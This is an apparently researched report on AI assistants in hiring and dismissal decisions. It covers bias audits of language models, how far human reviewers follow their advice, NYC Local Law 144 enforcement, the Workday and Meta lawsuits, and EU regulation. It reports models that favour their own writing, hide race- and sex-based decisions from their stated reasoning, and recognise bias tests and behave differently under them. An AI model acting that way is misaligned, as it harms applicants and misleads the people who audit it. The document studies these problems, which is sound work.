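When a firm fails to keep its AI assistant out of a hiring decision, applicants depend on the person who reviews the assistant's advice. Most providers' contracts require human review, and some laws impose fewer requirements on employers that have it. How much the review protects applicants depends on how biased or arbitrary the advice is and on whether the reviewer corrects it. Researchers have mostly tested the advice and the reviewers separately.

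### Matched CVs

Economists test for discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and comparing the replies. Researchers now run the same test on language models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, usually gave both applicants in a pair the same answer. It accepted only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later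 models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men in a different task, estimating salaries. The researchers turned 2,484 anonymised CVs into male and female versions and gave them to five models, mostly older ones. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of names, titles and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The two results are compatible, since a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them.

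Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on cases involving job applicants, borrowers and patients. They planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups. Chance alone would make one or two of these look significant, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none then showed a gap. When models ranked four job applicants, any penalty was smaller than about a twentieth of a place.

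The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as any demographic difference did. The applicant listed first gained a tenth of a place on average. It is unclear how large the effect would be in a list of 40.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognise the standard test, in which the applications are identical apart from the names. The models ranked all four applications equal and, when later asked the purpose of the request, called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Equal rankings of identical CVs may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The researchers based their rankings on lists in which the applicants' qualifications also differed. Models rarely identified these as tests unless a multiple-choice question suggested it.

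*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten models and found that the methods detected bias but generally ranked the models differently. An employer's choice of assistant could therefore depend on which audit it used.

### Adding a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from simple tests in which instructions against discrimination removed nearly all bias. They then added details that a real request might contain, such as the company's name, location and culture. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10%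 of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants.

The manager's request for the best five of 40 is about as selective as the top-10% rule, but she asks for a list, and these models judged applicants one at a time.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and found no mention of race or sex in its reasoning. The one-sentence justifications that the manager receives are unlikely to reveal more.

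Removing names from CVs can reduce bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs, and leaving out the name removed almost all of the effect. But Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, which a firm could not remove without deleting part of the applicant's record. Their remedy edits a model's internal representation of race and sex, and it kept gaps below 2.5 points. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that licenses a commercial assistant doesn't have.

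### CVs that a model wrote

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models rewrite them. As evaluators, most of the models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. These are relative increases, so a 10% chance would become 12% to 16%.

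Telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for CVs it had written by 17% to 63%. A manager would have to know about the problem to try either. Discrimination law would rarely help her applicants, because an applicant's choice of chatbot is not a protected characteristic.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening CVs could favour applicants who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified applicants who did not.

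### People who choose with biased advice

Whether any of this affects applicants depends on the person who acts on the advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three men to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

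Participants first chose without advice, then did three more rounds with recommendations the researchers had scripted. In one round, the recommendations treated the groups equally. In another, they favored only White applicants or only non-White applicants. In the remaining round, they had either a moderate bias based on how three real language models had ranked CVs for these jobs, or the reverse of that bias. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified applicants, so each valid choice included one or two White men. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two White men.

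| Advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Treats the groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Favours White applicants about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Favours the others about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only the others | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Participants resisted measurably only when the advice was completely one-sided, and even then most followed it. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in recruitment made a detectable difference.

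Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average when one-sided advice matched a common stereotype, by favouring White men for high-paid jobs and the other candidates for low-paid ones, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily. If so, reviewers may be less likely to notice bias in the newer models, because it often goes against the stereotype.

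The design makes following the advice look more careless than it was. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse applicant. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the study does not show that people would accept a clearly worse applicant on an AI's advice. Participants still chose him in 15% of the rounds, which the researchers excluded. This suggests that people can misjudge CVs when they have four minutes to read them.

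Wilson and colleagues also tested a remedy, an implicit association test that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Half the participants took it before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices, by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For Asian applicants, the change consisted of fewer selections for low-paid jobs, which is less stereotyped but doesn't help applicants who want those jobs. The result justifies a larger trial, but employers shouldn't rely on it yet.

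*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested another remedy, explaining to people how fair the AI's recommendation is. It reports that the explanations improved fairness, but the experiment used simulated parole decisions and scripted advice, so it is uncertain whether they would work in hiring.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found much weaker reliance in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, they had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a trust game. HR professionals earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums.

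Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a statistical model, either a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans or a "fair" one that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the system graded one applicant two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

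Even this limited influence changed which candidates were disadvantaged. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the generic system they favoured men, and with the fair one the gender gap disappeared, though the nationality bias remained. Reviewers who often disagree with an AI may not do so in the right cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission service that ran the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

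Several differences might explain why the American participants followed the advice much more closely. In the European experiment, the applicants differed visibly in education, age and interview score, the professionals had money at stake, and the researchers asked them to state their own preferences before showing them any grades. The manager also has applicants who differ and a reason to want a good one, but nobody asks her what she is looking for before the assistant answers, or warns her about its biases.

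### Recruiters at work

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recommendation system listed 100 candidates from the CV database. Recruiters could use or skip the list, then run their own searches.

Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's top recommendations, 0.81 for the selections of recruiters who skipped those recommendations, and 0.85 overall for the selections of recruiters who looked at them first. For the extra candidates this last group found in their own searches, the ratio was 0.88.

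So people can partly correct a skewed list, at least when they look beyond it. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the vacancy seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the gap. The ratio also doesn't measure who was best qualified, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. Its recruiters do this work all day and view about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, with names and photos hidden, so their working conditions are very different from those of a sales manager with a deadline.

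Real responsibility could make that manager more careful than a laboratory participant, because she will have to work with the person she hires. It could also make her more inclined to defer to the AI, since she can point to its recommendation if the hire goes badly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, argues that having a human in the process is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. It recommends testing this with randomised comparisons that record how long reviewers take and how often they correct errors.

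### Dedicated tools and improvised prompts

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a vendor compares its own dedicated recruitment model, trained on real hiring data, with several general models, and concludes that hiring can be fair without losing accuracy. The vendor has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies only to one product with a fixed way of scoring.

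If the manager reworded the improvised prompt or used a newer model, the assistant might name five other people. The list may not reflect much judgement either. In *You Are Rejected!*, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate they assessed. Asking for exactly five names would hide this problem, because the model has to leave out 35 people even if it can't tell the candidates apart.

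Dedicated tools can also fail. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study that found that one vendor's real hiring recommendations disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. Among people who applied for four jobs that the vendor screened, 10% were rejected for all four. Applicants were more likely to be rejected for every job they applied for than if the employers had decided independently.

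### The case against unaided managers

Without the assistant, the manager decides, and people discriminate too. Gao and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applications with typically White names received 50% more replies than identical ones with typically Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Keita and colleagues put its racial gap at 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 after adjusting for employer and occupation. These gaps are about as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, and larger than those of several newer models in the same kind of test.

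Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. Other research they cite found that disabled, older and less attractive applicants fared at least as badly. The American participants who chose evenly without advice are an exception, perhaps because they had carefully matched CVs and nothing to gain.

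Human discretion can also lower the quality of hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service companies that used a job test, in which managers who overrode the results more often tended to make worse hires. This is a good argument for relying on a validated test, but a weaker one for relying on a chatbot's shortlist, which nobody has checked against the later job performance of the people it picked.

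On this evidence, a firm can't assume that banning the assistant will make its hiring fairer. With some current models and a plain prompt, the ban might replace a small bias with a larger one. The better argument for a ban is that the firm doesn't know how its managers' prompts affect the assistant's advice. Managers also differ in their prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may do well with another. But if many employers use the same few assistants, the same applicants could be rejected repeatedly, as happened with the hiring vendor.

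### Signing off the top five

The manager who approves the assistant's five names has less information than anyone in these experiments. The American participants could read all five CVs and still mostly followed the advice. The manager sees only the names, so she can at most remove one that looks wrong.

The shortlist would not look biased either. If half her applicants are women, a gap of 3 percentage points between the sexes amounts to 0.6 of a person, and a gap of 12 points amounts to only 2.4 people. A firm would have to compare many shortlists to detect a gap of either size.

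If she asks for summaries instead, she at least sees something about every candidate. The matched-CV audits mostly tested verdicts and scores, so they provide less evidence about summaries. Keita and colleagues examined the short rationales that models wrote and found that the models used more words for warmth, and fewer for ability and drive, when describing the female versions. It is mildly reassuring that the models were mostly repeating adjectives already in the CVs, and that names and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect.

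Her review would be more useful if she read the CVs and chose her own five before seeing the assistant's, then looked again at anyone on only one of the lists. None of these experiments tested that order, but it would give her an opinion to compare with the advice. At the pace Wilson and colleagues allowed, about a minute for each qualified applicant, reading all 40 CVs would take her about 40 minutes, which is the time she was using the assistant to save.

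## Enforcement records, lawsuits and reported cases

The 35 applicants whom the manager turned down each received an ordinary rejection letter that didn't mention an AI assistant, and an outsider couldn't tell that she had used one. The applicants can use any legal rights they have only if somebody finds out how she chose. The best-documented attempt to make employers disclose their use of AI in hiring is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required them to publish bias audits of tools that heavily influence hiring or promotion decisions.

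### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after the city began enforcing the law, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the audit reports and candidate notices that it requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. Citywide counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits published in the first six months, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 audit reports by early November 2024.

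The students could not tell whether the 95% of employers for which they found no audit had broken the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and it decides for itself whether its tool is covered. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding no audit, and the table adds whether each would be a breach.

| Why a job seeker finds no audit or notice | Breach? |
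|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
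| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Possibly |

The students could therefore count the employers that complied, but they could not tell how many, if any, of the 373 without a published audit were in breach.

### Out of scope by the firm's own judgement

Whether the city's law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, which only the employer knows. If two firms run the same software on the same CVs, the law may require an audit from only one of them. According to *Null Compliance*, the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion about whether its tool is covered.

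Some employers have used this freedom. One lawyer said in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients put their audits aside after the city changed a definition in April 2023, because they considered people sufficiently involved in their decisions. Nobody outside those firms can check whether this is true. A firm can also believe it and be wrong, since its reviewers may mostly follow the tool, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

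Employers have a financial reason to avoid audits, because one that shows a disparity could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported that the tool selected every group at more than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A rate below 80% is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

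A firm that buys a recruitment tool knows it has one. The manager's firm bought an assistant for drafting and banned its use in recruitment, so its lawyers would say in good faith that it has no recruitment tool to audit. They would have decided this when the firm bought the assistant, perhaps a year before she pasted in the CVs. An inspector who relied on the firm's answer would miss her shortlist.

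### An enforcement system that waits for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

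The department had also reviewed 32 companies, all of which researchers or campaigners had listed as having published an audit, and identified one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors who conducted them. Because the department's review covered only these companies, it could not have caught employers that had published no audit.

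*Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits and would benefit from strict enforcement, report that the department declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified.

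DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement, partly because the department has promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. That could work for recruitment software, but an inspector who asks to see a general assistant will see only an empty text box. Better handling of complaints wouldn't help the manager's applicants much either, since people don't complain about a tool if they don't know it was used.

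In 2026, state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US lawsuit over AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that dates from 2023. Job applicants allege that AI features from Workday, an HR software vendor with more than 11,500 customer organisations, discriminated against them. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants with age discrimination claims to opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

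The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed their request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings, which Judge Rita Lin is due to hear on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

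Much of Workday's argument is about proof. To belong to the collective, a person must show that the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says the overwhelming majority have no evidence of that. According to the company, 112 of the employers the plaintiffs describe had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants to both groups report the same outcomes, rejection or no reply. It adds that the data disclosed so far do not include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

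These are a defendant's arguments, and the court may reject them. But the comparison between the two groups of employers illustrates the applicants' difficulty, because a rejection looks the same whether or not software contributed to it. Workday treats this as a weakness in the claims, but it is equally a reason not to expect applicants to prove much without records from Workday and its customers.

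Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", since recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If the court accepts that, applicants will have to pursue each employer separately, and an employer can answer that the software only assisted its recruiters.

### Why a vendor is easier to sue

Even with these problems, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have advantages over the manager's applicants. They can name a product and ask which employers switched on which feature and when. They can also compare thousands of decisions that the same software may have influenced, while the usual statistics don't work for a single vacancy.

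If half of the manager's 40 applicants are women and she picks five people, the most even result is three of one sex and two of the other. The selection rates are then 15% and 10%, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the 80% threshold. Every possible shortlist of five would fail the test, so we learn nothing about hers from the fact that it fails. The same ratio across a thousand vacancies that used one tool would be some evidence about the tool. A general assistant may also have influenced a thousand vacancies, but each manager will have typed a different request.

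| What the applicant needs | Recruitment tool | Firm's general assistant | Manager's private account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to suspect AI | A notice, a published audit or the vendor's name on the application page | A notice, if the firm knows about the use | Someone who saw the chat |
| A record of what it produced | Stored scores and settings | The conversation, if the firm keeps logs | The manager's chat history, unless she deletes it |
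| Comparable decisions | Possibly thousands | Few with the same prompt | Often none |

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. An applicant who asks for "all AI scores" may receive nothing, truthfully, from a firm that has no scoring tool. She would have to ask for everything the manager typed into any assistant about the vacancy, including on the manager's own phone, and few people would think to do so unless they already suspected the manager had used one. In the EU, applicants can ask a firm for the personal data it holds about them, but a firm that doesn't know about the manager's private account will leave out any chats there.

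### The Meta layoffs

A lawsuit against Meta is closer to the manager's case because one of the disputed systems is an assistant. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of the employees selected for layoff sued anonymously, according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026). They allege that Meta scored and ranked staff with several internal AI systems, including Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model, and a productivity score that drew on keystrokes, screen content and emails.

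According to the complaint, the systems kept scoring employees who were on medical or parental leave, so their scores fell. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that this "falls more heavily on women than on men" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

Meta denies nearly all of the allegations. One of its HR directors told the court that business leaders, not AI, had made the selections, using criteria such as job level, location and past performance ratings. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He saw "serious questions going to the merits", but the employees had no evidence to rebut Meta's account because "they were not in the rooms where it happened", a phrase that appears in Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. The judge therefore considered himself bound to accept Meta's account.

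Even if business leaders made every selection, an assistant's answers may have materially influenced their choices. Past performance ratings could also reflect an AI's judgement if it had helped write the reviews, and the complaint mentions AI-assisted review tools. The employees had not shown that either happened at Meta.

The judge did order Meta to explain how and why it had selected for termination four plaintiffs whose work visas it sponsored, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Rejected applicants would want the same kind of explanation, but these four obtained it because they might have to leave the country within 60 days, not because they had evidence about the AI.

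At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, a private procedure in which they could still seek an independent audit of the layoffs. Wiessner reports that most US workers have signed agreements to arbitrate. Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who proved that a system discriminates couldn't share the evidence with colleagues. Workday has no such agreements with its customers' applicants, which is one reason that dispute is in open court.

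Workers' lawyers told Wiessner that these obstacles explain why so few cases have become public. They have an interest in saying so, but their explanation is more plausible than the idea that managers hardly ever use AI this way, given how many managers say in surveys that they do.

### Works councils and private accounts

Employees' representatives are better placed than applicants to find out what happens inside a firm. In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination on certain subjects, which means the employer needs its agreement. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on whether this right covers ChatGPT.

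A medical technology manufacturer let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through private accounts, at their own expense, and put guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an interim order to stop both the use and the guidelines, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

The court refused. According to SHRM, an association of HR professionals, the court held that the guidelines concerned how staff carry out their work, which the council's right does not cover. The council also has a say over technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the court found that private accounts did not count as such a device. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) lists the private accounts and the fact that ChatGPT was not installed on company devices among the main reasons for the ruling.

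According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the decisive factor is how the company deploys the tools. If an employer supplies the accounts and can read the logs, it can monitor the staff who use them, and the council's claim becomes much stronger. This gives a firm that would rather not negotiate an incentive to leave its staff on private accounts, even though nobody can later trace a personnel decision there.

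The Hamburg case was about employees as users of ChatGPT, so it doesn't settle what say a works council has when managers use the tool to judge employees. The company's rule that staff must label work they produced with AI would help there, though. A manager who followed it would label her shortlist, and HR would know to ask about it even without access to her account. A manager who was already breaking a ban would probably leave the label off.

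### Cases that came to light

The clearest reported case of a general-purpose model contributing to a dismissal comes from an experiment in San Francisco, where an AI manager called Luna, built on Claude models, was assigned to assess staff at a shop called Andon Market. *AI Manager Fires Employee in San Francisco Experiment* (Sakshi Post, August 2026) credited Luna with the decision to dismiss a worker. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) gives a more careful account, in which Luna recommended the dismissal, and people shaped the decision and carried it out.

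On Corbeels's account, this is material influence, but an employer elsewhere could describe the same events as a human decision. The public knows about Luna's part because the shop was an experiment in AI management. The case also differs from the manager's improvised request because someone had deliberately given the system a personnel role.

Other reports rest on what employees say. In IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026), staff allege that shared accounts exposed their boss's conversations with ChatGPT, including some about whom to hire and dismiss. In *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig* (2026), the Swedish journalist Stenlund relays interviews by the technology site Futurism in which employees say AI had begun to steer recruitment and dismissals at their companies. The two articles appeared two days apart and may draw on the same interviews, so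 they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

If the staff with the shared accounts are right, they found out about the boss's questions by accident. With separate accounts, they would have seen only his decisions. The number of published cases depends on leaks, lawsuits and publicity at least as much as on how often managers ask AI about staff, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. An allegation also doesn't establish that the AI changed the outcome, because the boss may have asked ChatGPT about someone he had already decided to dismiss.

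Employers can read their workers' prompts more easily than workers can read their managers'. A Dutch company looked at the laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found that he had discussed his severance negotiations with ChatGPT, and dismissed him immediately. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) reports that a court found the chats did not justify immediate dismissal and awarded him £6,517.42. The consultant knew which chats his employer held against him, but a worker who suspects that a manager asked ChatGPT whether to dismiss him can't check the manager's laptop.

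## What the gap means for use-based regulation

The provider of the manager's assistant doesn't know that her firm is hiring, and the firm doesn't know that she asked the assistant for a shortlist. A law that attaches duties to a use depends on somebody knowing about the use, so it may not protect the 35 rejected applicants. Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Some would keep regulating AI by its use and hold users accountable, while others think a stated purpose is the wrong starting point for a product with so many possible uses.

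### Holding the employer answerable

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make the best case for continuing to regulate use. They argue that regulators should generally target what people do with AI and its consequences rather than the technology itself. A model that can sort job applicants can also write children's stories and computer code. Stories raise concerns about suitable content and code about security flaws, so a rule for the whole model can't address the concerns specific to hiring. Regulators would have to rely on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but reveal little about whether a manager treats applicants fairly.

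Rules that target a technology also encourage people to evade them. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, and according to Wang and colleagues, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random genetic changes. They still got marketable traits, at a risk that may be as great or greater. Similarly, a hiring law that covered only recruitment software would give firms a reason to switch to a general assistant. A law that covered hiring with any tool would remove that reason.

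On this view, the 40 CVs pose no special problem. The firm advertised the job, supplied the assistant and put the manager in charge, so it should answer for her shortlist. But it can't oversee a use it doesn't know about, or tell applicants about it. Defenders can reply that employers are already liable for much that managers do without telling anyone, such as asking a woman at interview whether she plans to have children, and that this liability gives employers a reason to train and check their managers. That reply supports making the firm compensate applicants afterwards, but it is weaker support for a duty to inform them beforehand, because a manager can put the firm in breach with a single forbidden prompt.

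If an employer discovers that a shortlist was made through forbidden use of an AI assistant, lawmakers could require it to tell the applicants and reconsider them. EU data protection law has a similar rule for breaches of personal data, which firms must generally report to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering them.

Wang and colleagues also propose tracing the steps that lead to a harm, then asking which practical obstacles the existing rules rely on and whether AI removes them. Their example is biological weapons, where the rules rely on the difficulty of getting dangerous materials and laboratory equipment. In hiring, the obstacle was having to buy the software. A firm that wanted to shortlist applicants this way needed a budget, a contract and probably somebody in HR or the legal department who knew the rules, but the manager needed none of these.

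A use-based law therefore needs another point at which the firm learns that it has duties. The firm could create one by asking the hiring manager, on the form that closes the vacancy, whether she used AI and for what. She might lie, but a manager who didn't know about the ban would have no reason to.

### Where a stated purpose stops working

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2021 that the distinction between provider and user could break down. They asked who would be the provider of a "bot" if someone used GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write Twitter posts. The draft Act assumed that a vendor would assemble a chatbot and resell it, but the underlying tools were becoming easy for anyone to configure. They suggested dropping the distinction and thinking in terms of hybrids of the two roles.

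The manager is such a hybrid, because she made a recruitment tool by typing a sentence and then used it herself. Giving her a manufacturer's duties would be absurd, so the suggestion needs lighter duties for people in her position. Requiring her to keep the CVs, the prompt and the answer together would be a reasonable start.

Discussing the Act's ban on social scoring, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also predicted that vendors would blame their customers for bad outcomes and customers would say the score had never decided anything. Workday has since argued in its defense in court that its customers made the decisions, and employers elsewhere have skipped audits because people were involved in the decisions.

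The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives once it is in use. The AI Act classifies a system earlier, by its intended use, so the risks can grow without adding to the provider's duties. Their criticism builds on work including *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* by Hacker and others (2023).

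If the manager connects an agent to her inbox and calendar and tells it to fill the vacancy by Friday, the agent may score the applicants as one of many steps, even though neither the provider's documents nor her instruction mentioned scoring. Her intentions, like the provider's, would then be a poor guide to how the agent was used.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, are more confident in the current categories. They think an agent's classification depends on the field it works in, and that one that screens CVs is high-risk "regardless of how its provider characterises the technology". They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory would work well for an agent with permission to change an applicant's status in a recruitment database, because the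 permission is evidence of the use. It would miss the manager's original request, because the assistant took no external action and only listed five names in a chat window for her to act on.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that these systems are hard to regulate because they do so many different things. They doubt that liability after the event can solve this problem, and prefer management-based regulation, which requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan their own controls. Under such rules, the manager's firm would have to write down how its assistant might be used in a hiring decision, what the firm does to prevent that, and how it would find out if it happened.

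An inspector could review such a plan without having to catch a manager using an assistant for a personnel decision, which helps because that use leaves so little trace. But a firm can file a sound plan and ignore it, so the inspector would also have to pick some recently closed vacancies and ask to see how the managers chose.

### Presuming that broad products cover hiring

The European Commission's draft guidelines keep the purpose test but reverse its default, so that a broadly marketed assistant counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category just by choosing how to describe its product.

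Under the presumption, providers no longer benefit from being vague about an assistant's intended purpose. The presumption also has some support in ordinary product law. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, cite the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers must protect people in any conditions of use that the manufacturers can reasonably anticipate. Anyone who sells an assistant to offices can anticipate that a manager will give it CVs.

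*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents, goes further. It concludes that when an employee uses a general agent to filter job applications, the agent's provider bears the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It reasons that someone must be the provider of such a system and that, according to the Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose.

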